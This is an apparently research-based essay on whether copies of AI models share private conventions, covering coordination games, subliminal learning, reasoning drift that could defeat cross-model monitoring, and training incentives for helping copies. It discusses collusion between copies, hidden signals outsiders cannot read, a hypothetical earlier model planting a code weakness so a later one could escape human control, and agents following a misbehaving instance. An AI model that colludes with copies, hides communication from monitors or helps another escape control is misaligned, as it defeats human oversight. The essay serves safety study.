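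Coordination generally got worse when the researchers then told the models that they were playing with an identical instance of themselves, even though a model with a stable idea of the natural code could have used this information to earn the full 10 points. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the barrier about 50% of the time when they saw a dog, down from more than 95%. As Bob, they also guessed more often instead of bailing out.

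These results are consistent with those of Ballestero and colleagues because the tasks differ. When two copies name a city, they answer the same question from the same prompt, so similar habits are enough for them to match. Alice and Bob get different prompts, and Bob has to reverse whatever rule Alice used.

The cat-and-dog game also punishes overconfidence. If Bob guesses correctly with probability $q$, a light code earns

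$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q-10$$

points on average, while removing the barrier reliably earns 5. The code is better only if $q$ exceeds 75%. Even the 72% agreement that copies reached when naming things would earn just 4.4 points here. A belief that a copy will probably think alike can therefore lead a model to take a bad gamble, even if the belief is often right.

Wording can also change these choices. GPT models removed the barrier more often when the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off". Translating the game into German changed several models' behaviour. Two copies given different descriptions of the same game may therefore fail to share a convention that they would share with identical prompts.

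### What changed with newer models

Hayler and colleagues repeated part of the test with newer models at three levels of reasoning effort. The prompt did not mention a copy. The table shows how often each model, playing Alice, removed the barrier. In the remaining trials it used the light.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
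| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 changed the most with extra reasoning, whereas GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 points at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Longer reasoning can help a model notice that no code exists or construct a convincing argument that one does.

Gemini 3 Pro had relied on a light code. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned exactly 5 points as Alice in all 20 games with four different Bobs, as it would if it always removed the barrier. A convention that copies of one version share may therefore disappear in the company's next version.

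### Two programs by the same model

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write complete strategies for the game as computer programs. Each model wrote six in separate attempts. This allows a more direct comparison between a model's habits and those of other models.

| Model that wrote the program | Paired with itself | Another program by the same model | Programs by other models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
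| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Programs by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 worked well with other programs by the same model and badly with programs by other models. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 did not show this pattern. Each of these two models often wrote programs that did not match one another, so identical weights did not ensure that two attempts produced the same code.

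The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model. If every program chose one of the two light codes at random, all three pairs would match one time in eight, so a perfect score in this game alone could be luck. The evidence that copies of Gemini 3 Pro share conventions is stronger, because its separately written programs scored almost the same with one another as with themselves in all nine games that Hayler and colleagues examined. In a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game, they scored 100 with one another but averaged −5.92 with programs by other models.

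Many of the codes came from putting words in order. Some programs paired "cat" with "light on", treating each as the first item in its list. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so paired "cat" with "off". Both rules look systematic, but they give opposite results. An alphabetical rule can also reverse in translation, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Different models can cooperate by matching signals to cards in order, when only one order seems obvious. In a small card game, the first player has card 1 or 2 and can signal with action A or C. Most of the programs that models wrote for this game paired A with 1 and C with 2. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 when playing together, while a safe strategy that needs no convention scores 8. Reinforcement learning methods that ignore the names of actions would choose the safe strategy.

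The poor results in the right-hand column do not apply to all current models. The newer coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote programs that could adjust to a partner's code.

### Codes invented from the same pictures

Similar models can also develop compatible codes when told to invent new words. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) showed ten pictures to a sender and a receiver in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. Each model separately invented a vocabulary meant to be hard for outsiders to understand. The sender then described one picture, and the receiver had to identify it without seeing the sender's word list.

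Pairs of the same model did better than mixed pairs. Two instances of GPT-4o identified up to 71% of flags and 60% of photographs, compared with 10% by chance. On average, they beat the best mixed pairs by about 30 percentage points. GPT-4o was also the best of the four models when the task was done in ordinary language, which may account for some of its lead. The models received no training for the game, so any shared code came from habits they already had.

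Other models can often guess such codes. In an exploratory test with 30 word pairs, *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) found that receivers from other model families decoded between 40% and 83% of a sender's hints.

### Agreeing on instructions instead of a code

To help models cooperate without relying on matching habits, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers share a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of general instructions that each developer adds to the prompt. The instructions don't refer to any particular game or code.

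Their handwritten version instructs a model, before it acts, to avoid signals that depend on a convention with an equivalent alternative and to avoid relying on roles that the players could swap. With these instructions, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in the cat-and-dog game in all 16 pairings as Alice and Bob. With examples of good cooperation in other games instead, some pairs still averaged −1.

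The instructions can make models too cautious, a limitation they share with off-belief learning. In the ten-round game, players can establish a code early by showing the hidden answer and then use it for the rest of the game. Without the instructions, two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100, and two of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the instructions, both pairs took the safe option every round and scored 50.

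The handwritten instructions helped less when models wrote programs, narrowing the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 propose and revise instructions, and kept those that helped programs written separately by Grok 4.1 Fast cooperate. The resulting instructions were about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten ones and advised models to choose actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations. They also helped Grok when it chose its moves directly, and slightly improved cooperation between programs by different models.

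### Do language models learn codes when they train together?

None of these experiments trained language models to cooperate with copies. The clearest earlier example involves much simpler models. In a 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, cited in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), the meanings of small language models' words shifted as the models learned to play description games together. Carmeli and colleagues cite 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues in which hidden signals emerged in language models under optimisation pressure. Neither result shows that copies of a current model share a code that separately trained models cannot read.

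Sullivan and Koller's own work shows how something similar could happen without a partner. They study models that write out their reasoning before answering and earn a reward only if the final answer is correct. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the correct answer, the chance of a reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x,z)\,\pi(z \mid x).$$

Suppose the model swaps two words whenever it writes its reasoning, and also swaps how it interprets them when it produces the answer. This reorders the terms in the sum without changing the total, so training does not favor the words' ordinary meanings. Similarly, self-play does not favor the original labels in a game over new ones if both players relabel the game in the same way.

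Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training places no upper limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit this drift. The proof does not guarantee that drift will happen, but their experiments provide evidence that it does, because separate runs that started from the same model and used the same data developed distinct ways of writing.

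They suggest that a model from one run might therefore struggle to monitor the reasoning of a model from another. Each run settles on its own use of language, which closely resembles the private codes in Hanabi. But the model was writing for itself and had no partner to coordinate with, so the result makes private codes in jointly trained models more plausible but doesn't demonstrate them.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

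Work that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025 is sometimes taken as evidence that copies can exchange messages outsiders cannot read. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any response that contains something other than properly formatted numbers.
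3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal. It sometimes says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it when teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when the two started from independent random weights. They argued that it happens because training on the teacher's output pulls a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

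A simplified calculation shows why. Let both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's new preference change its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Its output on number prompts changes by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how output responds to small changes in the weights at $\theta_0$. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

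$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's first update therefore never moves it away from the teacher's new weights, even though it is trained only on numbers. The calculation doesn't guarantee this for a student with different starting weights, because that student has a different $J$.

Later work has shown that the weights need not match. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small Pythia and OLMo models with different starting weights and training data. It compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in those cases.

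| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences passed between different models in every row, but they passed much more strongly when the teacher and student were built from the same base model. That advantage depends on the training method, and it was not consistent when students wrote their own text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word or word piece. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, the teacher passed on more of its preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model did.

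In some cases, the frequency of each number was enough to transmit much of the preference, without an elaborate code. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at random, keeping only how often each number appeared. These lists still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order may matter more in those models.

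Subliminal learning also works differently from a convention. The student picks up the teacher's preference for cats by training on thousands of lists, which changes its weights, rather than by reading a list and inferring the preference. Neither model is rewarded for communicating successfully. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking data can affect a copy of the teacher more than it affects a different model, but not that two running copies can communicate through such data.

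The effect can be fragile even between copies. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only about 13% when the test had none, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the model's weights instead of a small added set. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect by retraining all the weights of a Pythia model, so full retraining does not always prevent it.

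## Can copies use a private convention to coordinate without communicating?

Copies can coordinate without communicating if they only need to choose the same option, because they share the habit that leads to it. They can't pass information this way, since signalling requires an action that the partner can observe. A private code can therefore hide or compress communication but cannot replace it. Copies in separate episodes also need a reason to help one another, and self-play doesn't clearly give them one.

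### A private code still needs a channel

Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of a self-play policy playing the cat-and-dog game, but Bob cannot see the light bulb. Both follow the code "light on means cat", but Bob's input is the same whichever animal Alice sees. His guess cannot depend on the animal, so he does better by bailing out. Sharing weights with Alice doesn't help him, because training fixed those weights before the animal was chosen.

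If Bob can see the light, he can understand the signal without anyone else understanding it. An onlooker who considers both light codes equally likely still thinks there's a 50% chance that the animal is a cat after seeing the light come on, while Bob is certain. But if the onlooker later finds out which animal it was, they can work out the code from that one round. A code that matches Hanabi's five colours to five card positions takes a little longer to break, because the onlooker has to work out four of the colours before they can infer the fifth.

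A code can also give an action meaning beyond its literal content, as when naming a card's colour also means "play it". Alice still has to spend a hint token to give the hint, and every player sees her do it.

Partners may also get information from each other without explicit messages. If Alice says nothing about a card, Bob can infer that it isn't worth playing. Two language model instances that exchange no text may still have a channel if one can see which files the other has changed. A choice convention can help set up a channel, because two copies might independently think of the same file name for leaving notes, but one still has to write the note and the other has to read it.

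### Ten equal levers

The game with ten identical levers, in which two players earn a point for pulling the same one, has no channel at all. Suppose a policy pulls its favourite lever 90% of the time and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other nine, so that each of those has a probability of 1/90. Two copies that choose independently match with probability

$$0.9^2 + 9\left(\tfrac{1}{90}\right)^2 \approx 0.811.$$

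If a policy from another training run has the same habit but a different favourite, the two policies match with probability

$$2(0.9)\left(\tfrac{1}{90}\right) + 8\left(\tfrac{1}{90}\right)^2 \approx 0.021.$$

Two runs have the same favourite one time in ten, if each lever is equally likely to become the favourite. Randomly paired runs therefore match with probability

$$0.1(0.811) + 0.9(0.021) = 0.1,$$

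which is no better than choosing at random. The favourite raises the matching rate for copies by about 71 percentage points and, on average, does nothing for anyone else.

Larger groups are harder to coordinate. If ten copies must all pull the same lever, and each independently picks the favourite 90% of the time, they all pick it about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). If each picks it 99% of the time, that rises to about 90%.

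Copies can coordinate without recognising each other. An agent with a favourite lever can pull it every time, whereas a handshake would require an observable action. Even with an unknown partner, no other lever has a higher expected payoff.

### What the copies must have in common

Two copies with identical weights and inputs assign the same probability to each action, but they may choose different actions. The 2026 experiment *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* relies on this distinction. Its write-up adds that a model may not know its own probabilities, just as people would struggle to say how often they choose "paper" in rock-paper-scissors. Copies can still match without knowing their probabilities, because their choices depend on the probabilities themselves.

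The more random the policy, the less often its copies match. If the policy picks its favourite lever half the time, two copies pull the same lever only 28% of the time. Copies that use the same random numbers always match, even without a favourite, because they make the same draw. The random numbers are then a shared input, and running the copies with separate random seeds removes the advantage they give.

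The copies must also recognise their inputs as the same situation. Suppose the favourite is "the seventh lever on the list", and each player sees the list in a separately shuffled order. The seventh lever on one list is then equally likely to be anywhere on the other, so the copies match only 10% of the time. Different instructions or different memories of earlier events could have a similar effect. If each copy recognises the situation 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random, both recognise it 64% of the time. Their matching rate is then

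$$0.64(0.811) + 0.36(0.1) \approx 0.56.$$

Finally, the task has to call for the same action. If the players earn a point for pulling different levers, copies with a 90% favourite succeed only 19% of the time, whereas players who choose at random succeed 90% of the time. For a task with two roles, suppose each copy takes the first role with probability $p$. They fill both roles with probability

$$2p(1-p) \leq \tfrac{1}{2},$$

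so even the best policy fails half the time.

Whether two actions count as the same depends on how the policy represents them. When two robots approach head-on and each swerves to its own right, they move in opposite compass directions but follow the same rule, and they avoid a collision without communicating. Copies can also divide up roles if their inputs differ in a way the policy uses, such as a seat number. For example, a policy might learn to always cook in seat 1 and always serve in seat 2.

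Without such a difference, the copies can keep trying until they succeed. Treutlein and colleagues describe a method that Craig Boutilier published in 1999, in which agents choose randomly among the best actions until they coordinate. With two roles and even odds, this takes two attempts on average. But the agents must observe the outcome of each attempt to know when to stop.

### What training does to a favourite

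The definition of each training method implies how that method should affect a preference for one lever in the game with ten equal levers. These predictions are calculations, not experimental results.

Self-play turns any slight lead into a lever that the policy always pulls, as it did when nine of the levers were equal.

Under other-play, a randomly relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any lever. Every policy therefore has the same score, where $p_i$ is the probability that it pulls lever $i$:

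$$J_{\mathrm{OP}} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{10} = \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

Training neither rewards nor penalises a preference for any particular lever, so if the random starting weights favour the seventh lever, nothing in the objective removes that preference. Copies can then use it to coordinate after training, when the software stops shuffling the labels. Designers could prevent this by continuing to give each copy its own random labels, which would bring the matching rate back to 10%.

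Players trained with off-belief learning can also come to favour one lever, unless they move in turn with the first move hidden, as Hu and colleagues suggest. The second player then values every lever at 0.1 and chooses uniformly. The first player expects this and also chooses uniformly.

Small errors can still produce a favourite lever at higher levels. When the probabilities are nearly equal, the softmax rule multiplies a lever's lead by about $1/(10T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose $T$ is 0.01 and training noise gives the seventh lever a lead of 0.1 percentage points at level 1. At level 2, its lead grows to about 1 point for the second player and about 15 points for the first player, who responds to the second. At level 3, both players choose the seventh lever almost every time. At temperatures above 0.1, small leads shrink instead.

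High-entropy training also leads to uniform choice if the entropy setting $\alpha$ is high enough. Let $f$ be the probability of the favourite. Training can settle on that favourite only if

$$\alpha = \frac{10f-1}{9\ln\left(\dfrac{9f}{1-f}\right)}.$$

For the 90% favourite in the example, this gives a setting of about 0.20. The right-hand side never exceeds about 0.22, so every favourite fades at settings above that. At settings below 0.10, even a tiny lead grows. Between 0.10 and 0.22, the policy keeps a favourite that is already strong but loses a weak one.

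Greedification, which makes the trained agent take its most likely action, can then make it favour one lever again. Forkel and colleagues define it so that exactly tied actions share the probability equally, but they point out that two actions almost never tie exactly in practice, so the result is nearly always a deterministic policy. If a network gives the seventh lever 10.01% and every other lever slightly less, greedification makes it choose the seventh lever every time. Two copies of that network then always choose the same lever, while agents from separate training runs still match 10% of the time.

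| Training method | Copies that keep choosing randomly | Copies that take the likeliest action | Separate runs, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Other-play | 10% to 100%, depending on the start | 100% | 10% |
| Off-belief learning, ordered moves, no errors | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| High-entropy training, $\alpha$ above 0.22 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The third column assumes that the levers are not exactly tied. It also assumes that both copies see the same labels.

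Other methods don't reliably remove favourites either. If the software replaces 20% of a partner's moves with random ones, a lever the partner would have pulled with probability $p_i$ matches with probability $0.8p_i + 0.02$. The favourite is still the best choice, so training keeps it.

Training with a pool of partners can create a preference for one lever. Suppose that five of 30 partners prefer the seventh lever and no more than four prefer any other. The best response to this pool is always to pull the seventh lever, which matches a partner from the pool one time in six. All copies of the resulting agent will match each other, but an agent trained with another pool may choose a different lever. In their 2020 paper on other-play, Hu and colleagues noted in hindsight that k-level reasoning and population training were bound to fail in their lever game.

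Methods that prevent private signals may still let copies match their choices without communicating. To prevent this, designers have to change how the copies choose when they are in use. They can have each copy choose randomly among equivalent options, or show each copy the options in a different order. Either change would also prevent the copies from matching when the designers want them to.

### Separate episodes and separate rewards

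In the lever game, both copies earn the same point, so a shared habit is enough for them to coordinate. But copies in separate episodes may not share a reward. An episode is a stretch of activity that training scores as a unit, such as a game of Hanabi or a conversation with a user.

Suppose two copies of a language model work for different users, and one could prepare a file that would help the other. Their shared habits may lead both to pick the same place for the file, so they could coordinate without communicating. But preparing the file takes time away from the first copy's own task, so that copy also needs a reason to help.

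Copies can make matching choices across episodes without any motive to match. If two copies have to name a file and several names would work equally well, they may choose the same name out of habit. Neither gives anything up or has to care about the other. Someone who saw only the result could mistake this for cooperation.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. The intuitive episode is the natural unit that designers choose to reward, such as one game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively pushes a model to care about consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, that period can't exceed six months, but it can be much shorter.

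These two periods can differ. Suppose that each day, an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and that the designers call each day an episode. A standard policy-gradient method makes actions more likely when they earn more reward within an episode, so the agent learns to take the point, even though always giving would earn it 10 points a day from the second day on. Taking the point always adds 1 to the day's reward, because any gift from the previous day arrives whichever action the agent chooses.

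### How training can reward help for a later copy

Krueger and colleagues' *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses a similar game to test learning methods. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting always raises its reward on the current step but lowers it on the next. A method that optimizes only the current reward should learn to defect, and consistent defection passes the test.

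Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed this test even though it ignored later rewards. In results reproduced by Carlsmith, three of five Q-learning agents learned to defect, and the other two learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time.

This could happen in the daily game. An agent that usually gives also usually receives, so it learns that giving is followed by about 10 points. If it then switches to taking, it gets 11 points on the first day, because yesterday's gift still arrives, but only 1 point on each later day that it keeps taking. Its estimate for taking falls while its old estimate for giving stays high, so it goes back to giving and cooperates with its later self, even though it doesn't value later rewards.

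Selection between agents can also favour those whose behaviour in one episode helps in another. Krueger and colleagues found that one form of population-based training, which repeatedly copies the more successful agents in a group, favoured cooperation in a similar game. Carlsmith gives a made-up example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and the designers keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice points in early games to do better in the last would have an advantage. Carlsmith adds that such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from ordinary training updates.

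These experiments concern an agent that helps its successor, and they did not involve private conventions. They show that designers cannot tell which episodes a method links from their definition of an episode alone.

### Would the habit of cooperating with copies extend further?

In cooperative self-play, copies of an agent share a reward within each game. An agent that learns to help its partner in those games might go on to help copies elsewhere. If no move can affect another game, "help my partner in this game" and "help copies of me" lead to the same behaviour during training, so training doesn't distinguish between them.

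Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit by default, which supports part of this argument. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may still "care" whether a problem gets solved after the five minutes are up. Limiting a goal to one episode could take extra training. He also considers models that have to pursue an objective while their weights change within an episode. They might need to learn to coordinate with their future versions, and that habit could extend to later episodes. He calls such ideas quite speculative.

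However, ordinary training does not directly reward a model for helping a copy in another episode, and it penalises such help when it lowers the reward in the current episode. If a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a public appeal for someone to solve it within the next century, it gets a low score, and training makes that behaviour less likely.

This second argument is stronger when helping lowers the helper's reward. When it doesn't, training doesn't select against helping, just as other-play doesn't select against a favourite lever. Neither argument matters much for an ordinary Hanabi agent, whose moves can't affect any other game. Both matter more for a language model that works on shared files or writes code that later models will use.

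Designers can test whether a model gives up its own reward to help others, and discourage it from doing so. Carlsmith suggests offering a model a larger benefit later if it gives up reward in the current episode, then training it to refuse. He expects this to work less well once a model understands its own training, since a model with long-term goals might refuse the offer to avoid being changed.

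### Other motives for helping a copy

Copies might help each other because they are trying to achieve the same outcome. Carlsmith imagines an earlier model that could insert a hidden weakness into code, which a later model could use to escape human control. If both models are trying to bring about the same state of the world, the earlier one has a reason to help without any agreement or reward. Carlsmith considers similar values one of the most worrying reasons models might help each other, since models with similar designs and training data may well have similar goals.

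Copies with identical weights don't necessarily have a common interest, so the argument from similar values depends on what the copies want as well as on how similar they are. Two copies that both want a particular program to work have a common interest even if they never meet, but if each wants to raise its own score, they may want incompatible things even though their goals are worded the same way.

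Copies might also cooperate because their choices are correlated. In the daily game, an agent could reason that yesterday's copy probably thought the same way. Today's agent gets 10 points if both give but only 1 if both take. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that this reasoning could lead an agent to benefit its successors even if it cares only about the present.

But today's choice cannot change what yesterday's agent did. Taking the point adds 1 to today's reward regardless of what yesterday's agent passed on, so a policy-gradient method will train the agent to take it. The reasoning could still affect behaviour after training stops, or in cases where acting on it doesn't reduce the reward.

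The correlation may also be too weak to justify cooperation. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the other loses 1. Two copies that always make the same choice should cooperate, since each then gets 1 point instead of 0.

If each copy chooses at random with the same unknown probability, one choice is only partial evidence about the other. Suppose a copy considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect the other to cooperate with probability 2/3, and if it defects, with probability 1/3. Cooperating then earns an average of

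$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

whereas defecting earns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

So even a copy that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's should defect here. If it already knew the exact probability, it would learn nothing new about the other copy from its own choice.

Carlsmith also discusses deals between models that never interact, in which an earlier model helps a later one because it predicts that the later one will repay the favour. The later model could take the help and give nothing back. He takes the possibility of such deals seriously but thinks some writers, notably the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, assume too quickly that models will manage them.

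### Individual rewards and team rewards

The Kimi experiment tested what happens when training rewards copies individually. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 32 prisoner's dilemmas with different stories. They told Kimi in each prompt that the other player was an instance of the same model. None of the stories used obvious terms such as "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

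For each prompt, Kimi produced a group of 16 answers, and training scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Suppose 90% of the answers cooperate, with the payoffs above. In a large group, a cooperator averages 0.8 points and a defector 1.8. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though the group's average would fall from 0.9 to 0 if every answer defected.

In one story, two traders could keep their prices up or cut them. At the start of training, Kimi reasoned that an identical copy would make the same choice, so it kept its price up. After 70 training steps, it argued that cutting the price was better whatever the copy did. In this case, sharing weights and knowing it was playing a copy were not enough to preserve cooperation.

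Outside the games, Kimi also became 3.4 times as likely to say that the correct theory of rational choice is causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. This is some evidence that what a model learns from games with copies can extend to other contexts, though here Kimi learned to defect. The researchers chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to detect, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training.

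Rewarding the pair's total score would reverse the incentive. With the payoffs above, the total is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does, so each player adds 1 point by cooperating, whatever the other does. Some of the stories gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. In those stories, the pair gets the highest total, 9, when one copy defects and the other cooperates, so the copies would again have to take different roles without a way to tell themselves apart.

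Researchers already train teams of language models with a shared reward. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of team on maths and programming tasks, including one that votes on answers and one in which a coordinator directs other instances. They based the reward on the outcome, without separate credit for each role. A single policy that fills every role can learn from all the roles' data but becomes less specialised.

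A shared reward gives teammates a motive to help one another with their task. It does not reward them for helping another team of copies with a different task, so a motive to do that would have to come from generalisation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the possibility that team training contributed to an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI agents. It suggests that when one instance begins to misbehave in such a setting, others are likely to follow. But those agents were in the same swarm, so the incident is weak evidence about copies in unconnected episodes.
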